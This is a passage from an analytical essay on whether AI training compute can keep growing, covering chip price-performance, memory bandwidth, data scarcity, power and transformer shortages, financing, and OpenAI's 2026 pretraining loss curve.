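Epoch AI's data contradict the claim that chips have peaked. Since 2023, the average dollar spent on AI chips has bought 49 per cent more performance each year, with a 90 per cent interval of 36 to 66 per cent. Nvidia's GB300, from 2025, costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016, after inflation, but delivers about 200 times the performance. Performance per inflation-adjusted dollar therefore rose 37-fold, an average of roughly 49 per cent a year.

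Lower precision alone can't explain these figures. Epoch AI multiplies a chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each operation, so a chip that halves its precision and doubles its speed gets the same score. Epoch AI's Rahman also found, in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, that chips became 36 per cent faster each year at a fixed precision of 16 bits. This measures speed rather than value for money, but it also suggests that lower precision isn't the only source of improvement.

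The sales data offer some support for Dettmers. By Epoch AI's figures, the A100, which Nvidia launched in 2020, was about ten times as cost-effective as the P100 from four years earlier, an improvement of nearly 80 per cent a year. The GB300 came five years after the A100 and was about 3.6 times as cost-effective, an improvement of about 30 per cent a year. Price-performance has kept rising, but apparently more slowly than when tensor cores were new.

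Progress is also uneven, so a slow period can be mistaken for a limit. Performance per dollar rose at only 6 per cent a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Blackwell chips. One-off gains can add up to a long upward trend if engineers find the next one soon enough, and most of the features on Dettmers's list arrived during the years when cost-effectiveness rose 37-fold.

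The price of compute depends on business as well as physics. Google's TPU v6e, which the company built for its own data centres, delivers nearly six times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's H100. Much of that advantage arises because Epoch AI counts what Google pays its manufacturing partners, whereas Nvidia's customers also pay Nvidia's profit margin. More competition could therefore make compute cheaper even if chips stopped improving. Compute can also become more expensive; Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, reports that rising costs led Nvidia to revise its pricing strategy for its 2028 financial year.

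### Whether memory has kept up

Dettmers could reply that all these figures describe theoretical speed, which is useless if memory cannot supply data fast enough. Epoch AI acknowledges that actual performance per dollar can differ substantially from the specifications.

jianyuh's ratio is a partial answer. It has stayed near 300 from the A100 to Rubin, the generation that Nvidia began shipping in 2026, so arithmetic and memory bandwidth have grown roughly in step. However, the ratio counts numbers and not bytes. A 4-bit number takes up a quarter of the space of a 16-bit one, so memory has kept pace partly through lower precision, which is one of the gains that Dettmers expects to run out.

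Rubin fits Dettmers's description quite well. Amir (2026) reported in *Nvidia forced to dial back key bandwidth targets on Vera Rubin hardware* that Nvidia lowered several of the chip's specifications in the autumn of 2026. According to *Az Nvidia csökkentette a Vera Rubin hivatalos sávszélességi adatait*, from the Hungarian technology site PCWPlus, memory bandwidth fell from 22 to 19.2 terabytes a second, and the speed of the links between GPUs fell from 3.6 to 3 terabytes a second. The arithmetic performance did not change. To keep the chip busy, a program therefore has to use each number it fetches from memory about 15 per cent more often than Nvidia had planned. Moving data is the harder engineering problem, but Rubin's reduced memory bandwidth is still about 2.4 times that of Blackwell, the previous generation.

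### Dan Fu's reply

Dan Fu answered Dettmers within days. Fu leads work on kernels, the small programs that run directly on a GPU, at the cloud company Together AI. Together AI's *Research POV* (2025) summarizes his main point, that developers waste most of the hardware they already have. Leading training runs such as those for DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 often use only about 20 per cent of their chips' theoretical speed. Companies running finished models often use less than 10 per cent.

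If a developer raised training utilization from 20 to 40 per cent, the same chips would do twice as much useful work in the same time. With training compute growing fivefold a year, that doubling would equal about five months of growth. It would cut the reducible loss by about 10 per cent, according to the Chinchilla formula. Constantin put the best utilization observed on the A100 at about 60 per cent. Going from 20 to 60 per cent would equal about eight months of growth, and even going from 20 per cent to perfect utilization would equal only one year.

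This gain is also limited, since utilization cannot go above 100 per cent. Developers have been slow to achieve it. Epoch AI found that utilization rose 1.1-fold a year, and at that rate it takes about seven years to double.

The starting point is uncertain as well. Baobao Algorithm Notes, in *How Efficient Is DeepSeek V3?*, calculates about 37 per cent for one of Fu's own examples. Both numbers may be right, because DeepSeek trained the model largely with 8-bit arithmetic, and a GPU's theoretical speed at 8 bits is twice its speed at 16. The same run would reach 37 per cent of the 16-bit speed but only about 18 per cent of the 8-bit speed. DeepSeek has already achieved much of the gain that Fu describes if the 16-bit speed is the baseline, but most of it remains if the baseline is the 8-bit speed.

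Fu also argues that today's models don't reflect the latest hardware, because developers trained them on older chips. Developers have to install a new GPU in a data centre and finish a training run before anyone can use the resulting model. So even if chips had stopped improving in 2025, models would have kept benefiting from existing chips for a while.

Dettmers and Fu debated the question in The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026). Fu said that AI agents had become good enough to help write GPU kernels, which is among the hardest jobs in the field. Agents might therefore speed up the slow improvement in utilization. They would help less with memory, Dettmers's main bottleneck, because better memory also has to be manufactured and tested, and software cannot make that much faster.

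### How fast efficiency has to improve

Dettmers and Fu both describe gains that run out, so it matters how many the industry needs. Lu (2026), in *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*, adds time to the scaling law. Lu considers a developer with a fixed amount of energy to spend each year, whose efficiency (useful compute per unit of energy) doubles β times a year. After t years, the share of the original reducible loss that remains is:

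X = (1 + (2^(βt) − 1) / (β ln 2))^(−κ)

The exponent κ relates reducible loss to compute, and the expression in the outer brackets is the developer's accumulated compute as a multiple of the starting amount. Lu's chart uses 0.063 for κ, but the Chinchilla value of 0.154 makes the result easier to compare with the earlier figures.

Suppose efficiency doubles every two years (β = 0.5), which is about the historical rate for leading chips according to Rahman's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year*. After ten years, the developer has accumulated 90 times the starting compute, almost the 91 times needed to halve the reducible loss. Each later halving takes about 13 years. If efficiency never improves, compute grows by the same amount every year, so the first halving takes 90 years and the second takes more than 8,000.

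Repeated doublings thus turn diminishing returns into steady progress over time. But one doubling every two years is far too slow to sustain the industry's recent pace. Training compute has grown fivefold a year, and better methods have multiplied that by another factor of three, so effective compute has grown about 15-fold a year. At that rate, the reducible loss halves every 20 months. To match it on a fixed budget, efficiency would have to double about every three months.

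Chips alone fall far short of that. At 49 per cent a year, their price-performance doubles about every 20 months. Better methods double the value of each FLOP every seven or eight months, so together the two double the effective compute per dollar about every five and a half months. Higher spending has supplied the rest. At that rate of chip improvement, a fivefold annual increase in compute requires spending to grow about 3.4-fold each year. The table shows what would happen if some of these sources of growth stopped. It assumes fixed rates and counts longer training runs as part of spending.

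| What keeps growing | Yearly growth in effective compute | Time to halve the reducible loss |
|---|---|---|
| Spending, chips and methods | 15-fold | 20 months |
| Spending and methods | 10-fold | 23 months |
| Chips and methods | 4.5-fold | 3 years |
| Methods only | 3-fold | 4 years |

If chips stopped improving and nothing else changed, each halving would take about three months longer. If spending stopped growing instead, it would take 16 months longer. These sources of progress are not really independent, since a company that gets less for its money may spend less, and researchers may find fewer new methods without more compute for experiments. Even so, a halt in chip improvement is not enough on its own to justify Dettmers's forecast. The forecast also depends on budgets hitting a limit soon, either because of money or because nobody can build and power enough data centres.

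Lu divides efficiency into four parts: the silicon, the precision of the numbers, the design of the model, and the software and networks that connect the system. Cheaper transistors no longer provide all of the gains, so more of each doubling in efficiency has to come from the other three. Dettmers believes these are also close to exhausted, and describes the transformer, today's dominant model design, as near its physical optimum. Lu shows that scaling needs further doublings, but engineers may not achieve them.

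*The Price of Progress* (2025) reports that the price of reaching a given score on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering fell five- to tenfold a year. Chips that improve by 49 per cent a year explain between a sixth and a quarter of that fall, on a logarithmic scale. The rest came from better methods and from competition. This measures the cost of matching older models rather than building better ones, but it matters to anyone whose work an existing model can already do. A translation agency could expect its AI costs to keep falling for some time after GPUs stopped improving.

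### One or two more years

The first year of Dettmers's forecast ended in December 2026 with no sign of a halt. On 1 December, an Nvidia executive said the company was shipping more than 1,000 racks of its new Vera Rubin system a month (Park, 2026, *엔비디아 베라 루빈 '폭풍 출하'…한국산 HBM4도 '불티'*). Each rack is a cabinet that links 72 GPUs into one machine, so this comes to more than 72,000 GPUs a month. Nvidia also says Vera Rubin generates ten times as many tokens as the previous system for the same electricity, but that figure is for running models and doesn't imply a tenfold gain in training.

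Some of the improvement probably came from the design of the whole rack. Dettmers had excluded rack design from the claim that GPUs were finished, but predicted that its gains would run out in 2026 or 2027. There are hints of trouble with Nvidia's next products. According to Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin*, Nvidia said its plans were intact but did not address rumours that its next rack design had slipped from 2027 to 2028. Tom's Hardware, in *Nvidia reportedly testing lower memory configs of Rubin Ultra*, reported that Nvidia was testing versions of its next chip with less memory because of a shortage. A shortage can slow the industry as much as a physical limit can, but new factories can end it.

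Developers' 2026 training runs are harder to check. Epoch AI's growth estimate and OpenAI's falling loss show no halt, but the largest run with a public estimate is still Grok 4, from July 2025, so outsiders can't tell how much larger the 2026 runs were. Fu's point about the delay applies here too, because models trained on large numbers of Rubin chips will mostly appear in 2027 or later.

Construction points to further growth. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks the chip industry, counted 60 gigawatts of data centres under construction in October 2026 and expected 50 gigawatts to be added in 2027. For comparison, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) put the world's AI data centre capacity at about 30 gigawatts at the end of 2025.

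The two-year version of the forecast runs until December 2027. Rubin is already in mass production and a lot of capacity is being built, so the physical limits of chips are unlikely to stop scaling by then, though a lack of electricity, data or money could.

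## The argument from data, electricity and money

Besides chips, a larger training run needs text to learn from, months of running time, a data centre with enough electricity and someone to pay for it all. A shortage of any of these could slow the growth of training compute even if chips kept improving. Some shortages would only cause delays, although skeptics tend to call them all walls. A long wait for electrical equipment postpones the next data centre, whereas a fixed stock of text can run out.

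### When the text runs out

In the Chinchilla formula, a bigger model does nothing to reduce the loss that comes from limited data. A model a thousand times larger than Chinchilla, trained on the same text, would still have that whole penalty. Developers therefore have to increase the data along with the model. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, a study they later updated with 2024 figures, express the rule as:

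D = √(20C / 6)

D is the number of training tokens, C is the training compute and 20 is Chinchilla's ratio of tokens to parameters. Because of the square root, 100 times as much compute needs ten times as much text. If compute grows fivefold a year, the text has to grow about 2.2-fold a year. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that the web grows by no more than 10 per cent a year. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) concludes from the same mismatch that data, not compute, will limit AI in the long run. It lists non-English text, good code, mathematics and medical data as especially scarce.

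Villalobos and colleagues estimate that the web pages that search engines index hold about 510 trillion tokens, with a 95 per cent interval of 130 to 2,100 trillion. Adding private posts and messages brings the total to about 3,100 trillion. Only 10 to 40 per cent of web text is good enough to train on, but developers can use the good part several times. These adjustments roughly cancel out, leaving the equivalent of 400 trillion tokens from the indexed web. By the formula above, that is enough for a training run of about 5 × 10^28 FLOP, or 100 times Grok 4. The study's median date for reaching that point is 2028, with a range of 2026 to 2032. Fivefold yearly growth in training compute from Grok 4 gives the same year.

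Many developers train a fairly small model on far more text than the formula recommends, because a small model is cheaper to run afterwards. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that this would bring the shortage forward by about a year.

Newer model designs also need more text. A sparse model uses only some of its parameters for each token, so it takes less compute to train to a given quality. Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI compute on the forum LessWrong, argues in *Slowdown after 2028* that a very sparse model needs about 240 tokens for each parameter in use, not 20. A run of 5 × 10^28 FLOP in 2028 or 2029 would then need 1,400 trillion tokens. Nesov suggests a developer might have 100 trillion and would have to go through them 14 times. He has since used milder figures for 2028, in which a run of 2 × 10^28 FLOP needs 900 trillion tokens, 4.5 times the supply of 200 trillion, counting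 images and video.

The scaling formula can be used to estimate roughly how much such a shortfall would matter. Suppose the developer repeats no data and uses the leftover compute for a bigger model. With the corrected Chinchilla constants from Besiroglu and colleagues, a 4.5-fold shortfall raises the reducible loss by 15 per cent, which is like losing a little over half of the training compute. If compute grows fivefold a year, that sets the developer back about six months. A 14-fold shortfall is like losing almost nine-tenths of the compute, which sets the developer back about 16 months. These constants come from much smaller models that were not sparse, so the true effect could be quite different.

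At first, a shortage of text only makes compute less effective. But if the amount of data stays fixed, the data penalty never falls, and each increase in compute achieves less until it achieves almost nothing. The limited supply of natural text could therefore eventually stop progress in pretraining, unless developers find a substitute.

### Repeated text and synthetic text

The cheapest response is to train on the same text more than once. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) summarizes the best-known experiments, from 2023. Up to about four passes over the data worked almost as well as new text. Further passes helped noticeably until about the 16th, and the gains ended at 40 passes. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) describes this as a ceiling on effective data that extra passes can't raise.

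Repetition can also do harm. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports training a model with 300 million parameters repeatedly on 200 million tokens. The loss fell at first, but after too many passes the model overfitted, learning the particular text at the expense of predicting new text. Making the model ten times larger lowered the loss by less than 0.1, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

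By these results, repetition could cover most of a 4.5-fold shortfall but not a 14-fold one. One reader of Nesov's essay doubts it could cover even most of the smaller shortfall. The 2023 experiments used less than a trillion tokens, whereas developers have recently disclosed datasets of 36 to 40 trillion. A dataset that large probably already contains many differently worded explanations of the same facts, so a second pass may add less than it did in the experiments. Nobody in the discussion could point to a test of this.

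Developers can also have models write new training text, known as synthetic data. Models can produce plenty of it. Villalobos and colleagues cite a report that OpenAI's models were producing 100 billion words a day, or about 36 trillion a year. But models that train repeatedly on their own output can gradually lose the variety of human writing. Mixing in human text reduces the problem.

Synthetic data works best where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics, programming and games. The developer keeps only the proofs and programs that pass. No program can check whether a chapter of a novel is good, so it is much less clear that synthetic data can replace human prose.

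Stanford HAI reviewed the evidence in 2026 and found no definitive proof that synthetic data can make up for a shortage of real data in pretraining. Mixing the two sometimes made training five to ten times faster, but the final models were no better than those trained on real data. The results were more encouraging for later training, including reinforcement learning. The review also cites an estimate that AI has written more than half of newly published online content since January 2025, so developers who collect new web pages will get synthetic text even if they don't want it.

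In December 2023, before these results, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote *Will scaling work?*, a debate between an imaginary skeptic and an imaginary believer. The skeptic expected high-quality text to run out in 2024, and calculated that an AI able to write a scientific paper would need 100,000 times more data than existed. The believer replied that researchers had barely begun to try synthetic data. Training runs kept growing after 2024, so the skeptic's date was wrong, at least as a limit on scaling. But synthetic data is still unproven for general pretraining.

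Other sources of data are smaller or harder to use than they look. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that the web's images are equivalent to 300 trillion tokens and its video to 1,350 trillion, and judge that neither would prevent a shortage. Private messages and posts would postpone it by about a year and a half, but using them would gravely violate users' privacy. Ten million people typing eight hours a day could produce 70 trillion words a year, but their wages would total hundreds of billions of dollars.

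Developers pay for smaller amounts of good text. Stanford HAI reports that Amazon agreed in May 2025 to license New York Times articles for training. Scarcity gives some bargaining power to publishers and authors, mainly those whose writing is hard to replace and who can stop developers from taking it without paying.

### Why training runs stop getting longer

Longer training runs have provided about a third of the growth in training compute, but developers will probably stop lengthening runs before they run out of text to train on. A developer who starts a nine-month run in January has to use the methods, and mostly the chips, available at the time, while a rival who waits until June has less time to train but can use better methods and hardware.

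Epoch AI estimates that better methods multiply the value of compute threefold a year and better chips 1.35-fold, or about fourfold together. If a developer wants the best possible model by a fixed date, the effective compute of a run lasting T years is proportional to:

T × 4.05^(−T)

Starting earlier raises the first factor but lowers the second. Their product is greatest at T = 1 / ln(4.05), or 0.715 years (8.6 months). That matches Epoch AI's median estimate of the longest sensible run, which has a 90 per cent interval of 6 to 14 months. If run lengths keep growing 1.4-fold a year, they will reach this limit around May 2027.

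After that, longer training runs would no longer add to growth. If everything else stayed the same, training compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year instead of fivefold. This limit lowers the growth rate once but cannot stop growth. Developers can compensate by using more chips, spreading a run over several data centres, or adding new chips partway through.

The limit would also arrive sooner if research sped up. If methods improved sixfold a year, the top of Epoch AI's range, the best length for a run would fall to under six months. Runs would then get shorter because progress was fast, so shorter runs alone are not evidence that AI is slowing down.

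### Electricity and construction

Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*, an earlier study of the same constraints, predicted that power would run short first and chip manufacturing second. According to Stanford HAI, the world's AI data centres had 30 gigawatts of power capacity at the end of 2025, more than double the 13.5 of a year earlier. AI chips account for only about 12 of the 30 gigawatts, and cooling, networking and other equipment take the rest.

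Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that OpenAI's capacity rose from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to 1.9 in 2025, and that the company forecasts a "low double-digit" figure for 2027. A training run that used up the stock of text would take 5 × 10^28 FLOP. On chips like OpenAI's 2025 fleet, at 40 per cent utilization, it would need about 6 gigawatts for nine months. That is three times OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025, but perhaps half of what it plans to have two years later, and newer chips would need less power.

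The power grid grows far more slowly. Data centres' demand for power is rising 19 per cent a year while the grid expands by 2 per cent, according to figures from the insurance broker Howden that Arshad (2026) reported in *A ‘mismatch in timing’*. Generating enough electricity is only part of the problem. Data centres also need electrical transformers, which convert the high voltage of long-distance lines to a voltage that a building can use. (They have nothing to do with the transformer design of language models.)

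Large transformers take an average of 128 weeks to arrive, and the biggest take 144, according to a survey by the consultancy Wood Mackenzie cited in *The Four-Year Wait for a Transformer* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026). A data centre takes about two years to build, so even if a company orders a transformer on the day construction begins, the finished building will stand without power for nearly six months. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University found that transformer supply could fall well behind demand as early as 2027 and that the United States could face acute shortages by 2030, as Trapnell (2026) reported in *US power grid faces looming crisis over energy roadblock*. Because data-centre developers can pay more than most buyers, part of the shortage will fall on utilities and their customers, through higher bills and less reliable power.

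Bigger projects run into slower suppliers. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives these estimates of how long a developer has to wait:

| What the developer needs | Investment in compute | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Rented GPUs | under $30 million | almost none |
| Purchased GPUs | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
| A new data centre | about $3 billion | 1–2 years |
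| A very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A major upgrade to a chip factory | about $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new advanced chip factory | about $300 billion | 4–5 years |

These waits slow investment as well as construction. Investors are unlikely to pay for a thousandfold expansion all at once, because they want to see what the last increase earned before they fund the next. Longer projects delay that evidence. Epoch AI estimated that each tenfold increase in a developer's compute adds about a year to the wait, which would delay the first trillion-dollar cluster from around 2030 to around 2035.

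Investors have so far been less patient than this argument assumes. Epoch AI started from 2.2-fold annual growth in OpenAI's compute spending, but OpenAI then planned to triple that spending in 2026. Some builders have also beaten the usual schedule. xAI finished its first Colossus data centre in 122 days, although Meta expects its Hyperion site to take four to five years.

The main alternative to the grid is a private power plant. Chevron ordered seven large gas turbines about two years before signing the contract to supply Microsoft with their electricity. The manufacturers GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Power are expanding production, and the Italian company Ansaldo has returned to the American market, as Sonal Patel (2026) reported in *Ansaldo Returns to U.S. Gas Turbine Market*. Limited access to electricity is already delaying individual projects, and the delays could become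 severe between 2027 and 2030. But factories can make more turbines and transformers, so an equipment shortage is a reason to expect slower growth rather than an end to it.

### Who pays for it

Spending on AI is already large relative to the whole economy. OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to its president's testimony, cited by Epoch AI. Anthropic was due to increase its spending from about $3 billion in the first quarter to $6 billion in the second. Capital spending on AI by all companies was approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1 per cent of world output and 3 per cent of American output.

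Revenue has grown quickly too. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first three months of 2026 and reportedly approached $45 billion by May. But companies have to pay for data centres before they earn anything from them, and they now borrow more of the money to do so.

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, warned that the financing of AI was "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". Financing is circular when, for example, a chipmaker invests in a company that spends the money on its chips. Such links make trouble at one firm more likely to spread to others. The Bank expected bond issues by the largest cloud companies to more than double in 2026 to over $305 billion, about 8 per cent of all borrowing by companies with good credit ratings. According to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing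 Poses Threat* (2026), the Bank put those companies' debts and off-balance-sheet commitments at more than $4 trillion. Dina's *‘Not everybody always wins’* (2026) gives a broader count of AI debt, which had reached about $450 billion for the year by October.

The Bank also suggested that AI companies may be borrowing enough to push up interest rates around the world, which would make their own next data centres more expensive. In its report, the Bank warned of fragility but did not forecast that lending will stop. It expects AI companies to need even more finance in 2027.

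A worked example shows how soon the growth in spending has to end. Suppose a developer spends $25 billion on training in 2026, about what Nesov estimates for building a leading training system that year, and triples its spending every year. That is slightly slower than the 3.4-fold annual growth needed to keep training compute growing fivefold a year. Suppose also that the developer's revenue starts at $50 billion and doubles every year, while American output stays at $33 trillion, as Epoch AI's percentages imply.

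| Year | Training spending | Share of the developer's revenue | Share of American output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $25 billion | 50% | 0.1% |
| 2027 | $75 billion | 75% | 0.2% |
| 2028 | $225 billion | 113% | 0.7% |
| 2029 | $675 billion | 169% | 2% |
| 2030 | $2,025 billion | 253% | 6% |

In 2028, training alone costs more than the company's revenue, without counting staff or the cost of running its models. The company could borrow the difference for a year or two. If revenue also tripled every year, training spending would stay at half of revenue but would still reach 18 per cent of American output by 2031. One company could spend that much only if AI had already transformed the economy.

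Nesov reaches a similar conclusion assuming slower growth. *Slowdown after 2028* projects that the cost of a training system will rise 2.35-fold a year, to $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. Nesov considers $140 billion barely plausible and $770 billion out of reach unless AI becomes much more capable by 2030.

How much investors will pay depends on what AI can replace. Judging by today's technology giants, the discussion under Nesov's essay estimates that a successful company could bring in around $100 billion a year from a product that is mildly useful to everyone. If AI can do people's jobs, the relevant market is a share of the world's wages, which come to tens of trillions of dollars a year. Financing on the scale in the table therefore depends on AI taking over a great deal of paid work. If it does not, funding runs short around 2028 or 2029 and compute grows more slowly.

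### What happens if spending stops growing

Even with a flat budget, a developer could buy more compute each year as chips improved. Nesov calculates that the compute of training systems would then grow 1.4-fold a year, down from about 3.55-fold. These systems are on course to become about 2,000 times more powerful between 2022 and 2028, and at the slower rate the next 2,000-fold increase would take until about 2050. Epoch AI also sees no reason to expect a wall in 2029, because companies could keep adding new chips to their existing ones and could train new models on a fixed amount of compute.

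Some of the slowdown would come even if funding continued. A later projection in *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform* puts the largest practical models at an estimated 2 trillion total parameters in 2025, 20 trillion in 2026, 200 trillion in 2028 and 2,000 trillion in 2032. The first tenfold increase takes one year, the second two and the third four.

*What will AI look like in 2030?* (Owen, 2025), a report that Google DeepMind commissioned from Epoch AI, is more optimistic. It argues that developers can probably overcome the limits on data, power and money until 2030, although investment would have to reach hundreds of billions of dollars. This is easier to believe about data and power than about money, because a developer with enough money can work around a shortage of text or electrical transformers, but has no such remedy if lenders and shareholders lose confidence.

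Investors could also lose confidence much faster than shortages of data or electricity would develop. In the week before the Bank of England's report, companies in the Nasdaq composite index lost more than $4 trillion in market value, though prices then partly recovered. If a larger fall left AI companies unable to sell bonds, they might cancel data centres within months, and compute could briefly stop growing. One scenario in the discussion under Nesov's essay is a slump of this kind in the early 2030s, in which some AI companies go bankrupt and investment then starts growing again from a lower level.

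## The case that more compute still pays

OpenAI's measurements from November 2026 are the best public evidence that bigger training runs still bring worthwhile gains. Many observers had concluded the opposite after OpenAI's largest model disappointed its users in 2025 and the next model used less training compute. Another argument is that even small improvements can greatly increase the amount of work a model can finish.

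### OpenAI's loss curve

OpenAI published the losses of 13 base models it had trained since GPT-3.5, up to GPT-6.2 Astra and an unreleased internal model. Pachocki wrote that the company hesitated to publish them because they help competitors judge its progress. Every model had to predict the same sample of OpenAI's own code, which the company had kept out of training. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) lists the main results. The last column of the table below converts each loss into the probability that the model typically gave to the correct token.

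| Model | Loss | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| Current models | below 0.8 | 45% or more |
| A newer model | about 0.76 | 47% |

Pachocki associates each drop in loss with new abilities, so a rise from 40 to 47 per cent may matter more than its size suggests. GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation, and GPT-4 could reason usefully in writing, which made reasoning models possible. Models with a loss below 0.8 brought large advances in mathematics and computer security. Soon after OpenAI switched to a model with a loss of about 0.76, solutions to long-open mathematical problems appeared one after another in a single Slack thread. Pachocki expects a loss between 0.68 and 0.70 to bring more abilities that will change the field, but doesn't know which ones.

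The loss began falling faster after February 2026. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, which evaluates AI models, fits two straight lines to the data. The loss fell by 0.022 a year up to that month and by 0.156 a year afterward, about seven times faster. The fit leaves out the internal model, so the acceleration does not depend on it.

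Progress in the earlier years was less steady than even the slow line suggests. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. The exception was GPT-4.5, a larger model that scored about as well as the much later GPT-5.5. OpenAI's main models didn't start improving on this measure again until GPT-5.3.

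In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong user gw offers a mundane explanation for the sudden drop: OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of saved-up research, using computing capacity that had accumulated in the meantime. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a base model from about March 2026, codenamed Spud, in similar terms. gw doesn't claim to know that this explanation is right, but considers it the default that other explanations have to improve on.

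If gw is right, the recent pace is partly catch-up and should not last. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to the model with a loss of 0.76 in late 2026, the loss fell by 0.15, or about 0.04 a year. That average is roughly twice the slow rate and a quarter of the fast one, and is probably a better guide to the long-term trend than either.

Kaplan (2026) released Anthropic's own loss curve on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, and like OpenAI's, it falls over time. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, was the lead author of the 2020 scaling curves. The two companies test on different data, so nobody can use the curves to tell whose models predict better.

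### What the curve leaves out

Because OpenAI's chart leaves out training compute, outsiders can't calculate how much compute each improvement took. As a rough estimate, the 2020 scaling formula implies that cutting the loss from 0.91 to 0.76 takes about 37 times as much effective compute. The true figure could be quite different, because the formula sets no lower limit on loss and was derived from web text instead of code. At the industry's recent rate of growth, effective compute increases 37-fold in about 16 months, but OpenAI took more than three and a half years to make this improvement. The gap fits gw's account of two lost years, but it would also fit a curve that is starting to flatten.

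The measurements are therefore compatible with steeply diminishing returns. They do contradict the stronger claim, popular in 2025, that pretraining had stopped improving models.

The measurements are also in doubt. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz notes a concern that the chart may not correct for this. Suppose a file has 100 tokens and a model's loss is 0.90 on each, for a total of 90. If a new tokenizer splits the same file into 95 longer tokens and the model predicts the whole file equally well, its loss per token rises to about 0.95. Without a correction, some of the flat stretch after GPT-4 could be progress that the chart doesn't show.

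Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artifact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible, and adds that OpenAI admits it has little test data. One worry is that recent models train on more code, so a test on code might exaggerate their general improvement. Ivanov checked this indirectly by measuring the losses of open-weight models on code, web pages and a miscellaneous collection, all written after the models' training data ended. The three losses correlated strongly, which makes it less likely that code is a special case, though OpenAI's models could still differ from open ones.

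Pretraining loss also doesn't measure improvements made after pretraining. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o with o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. The two had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best capability scores rose almost twice as fast from April 2024 as before. The pretraining loss of OpenAI's models barely changed during that faster period.

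The reverse happened in 2026, when OpenAI's loss began to fall much faster but two indices that combine many capability tests stayed on trend. METR offered a hypothesis to explain this gap on 5 December, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Models may differ in how much they gain from writing several tokens, such as when they reason before answering, and a test of single-token predictions does not capture this. In any case, a year of rapidly falling loss is weak evidence that models became more useful at the same rate.

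### Why GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025, a few months after the first headlines that scaling was dead. Transformer quotes Josh You of Epoch AI, who believes that OpenAI found the model worse at programming than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from Anthropic, and considered this a disaster. GPT-5 followed in the summer. It would have needed roughly 10^27 FLOP if OpenAI had kept increasing training compute as it had from GPT-2 to GPT-4, but it probably used less compute than GPT-4.5.

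Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that training after pretraining had become a better use of money. Developers used to put about 100 times more compute into pretraining than into all later training. Around September 2024, researchers found ways to make much better use of reinforcement learning. Tripling the compute for later training then helped at least as much as tripling it for pretraining, and cost far less because the starting amount was so small.

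Epoch AI illustrates this with round numbers. Under the old methods, a developer might spend $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on later training. With the new methods, the developer could get the same performance by spending $20 million on pretraining and $2 million on later training, which cuts the total from $202 million to $22 million. The tenfold saving in pretraining is a rough estimate that varies from one test to another.

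OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. But reinforcement learning requires many experiments, which are slower and more expensive on a large model, and good training tasks, which take time to design. Anthropic was ahead in programming, and customers had been expecting a model called GPT-5 since late 2023. Epoch AI thinks that OpenAI did as much reinforcement learning as it could on a smaller model and released the result.

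Chips were scarce too. Josh You estimated that OpenAI had about 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025 and that a run of 10^27 FLOP would occupy at least 200,000 of them, probably more, for months. By one estimate, serving users took 44 per cent of OpenAI's compute, leaving about 280,000 GPUs for everything else, including experiments.

OpenAI did not reduce its overall use of compute. Epoch AI estimates that its spending on compute for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. Only the final training run shrank, while the experiments that made it more efficient took a growing share of the budget. Skeptics who judged the returns to scaling by the size of GPT-5 considered only part of that spending.

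Epoch AI did not expect the cheap gains to last. By one estimate, developers could increase compute for later training tenfold every four months. At that rate, if later training starts with a hundredth of the compute used for pretraining, it matches pretraining after eight months. From then on, each tenfold increase is a major expense, and bigger pretraining runs become attractive again. Epoch AI therefore predicted that GPT-6 would use much more training compute than GPT-5 and probably more than GPT-4.5. It acknowledged that the prediction could be wrong if text or good tasks for reinforcement learning ran short.

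### What outsiders know about the 2026 models

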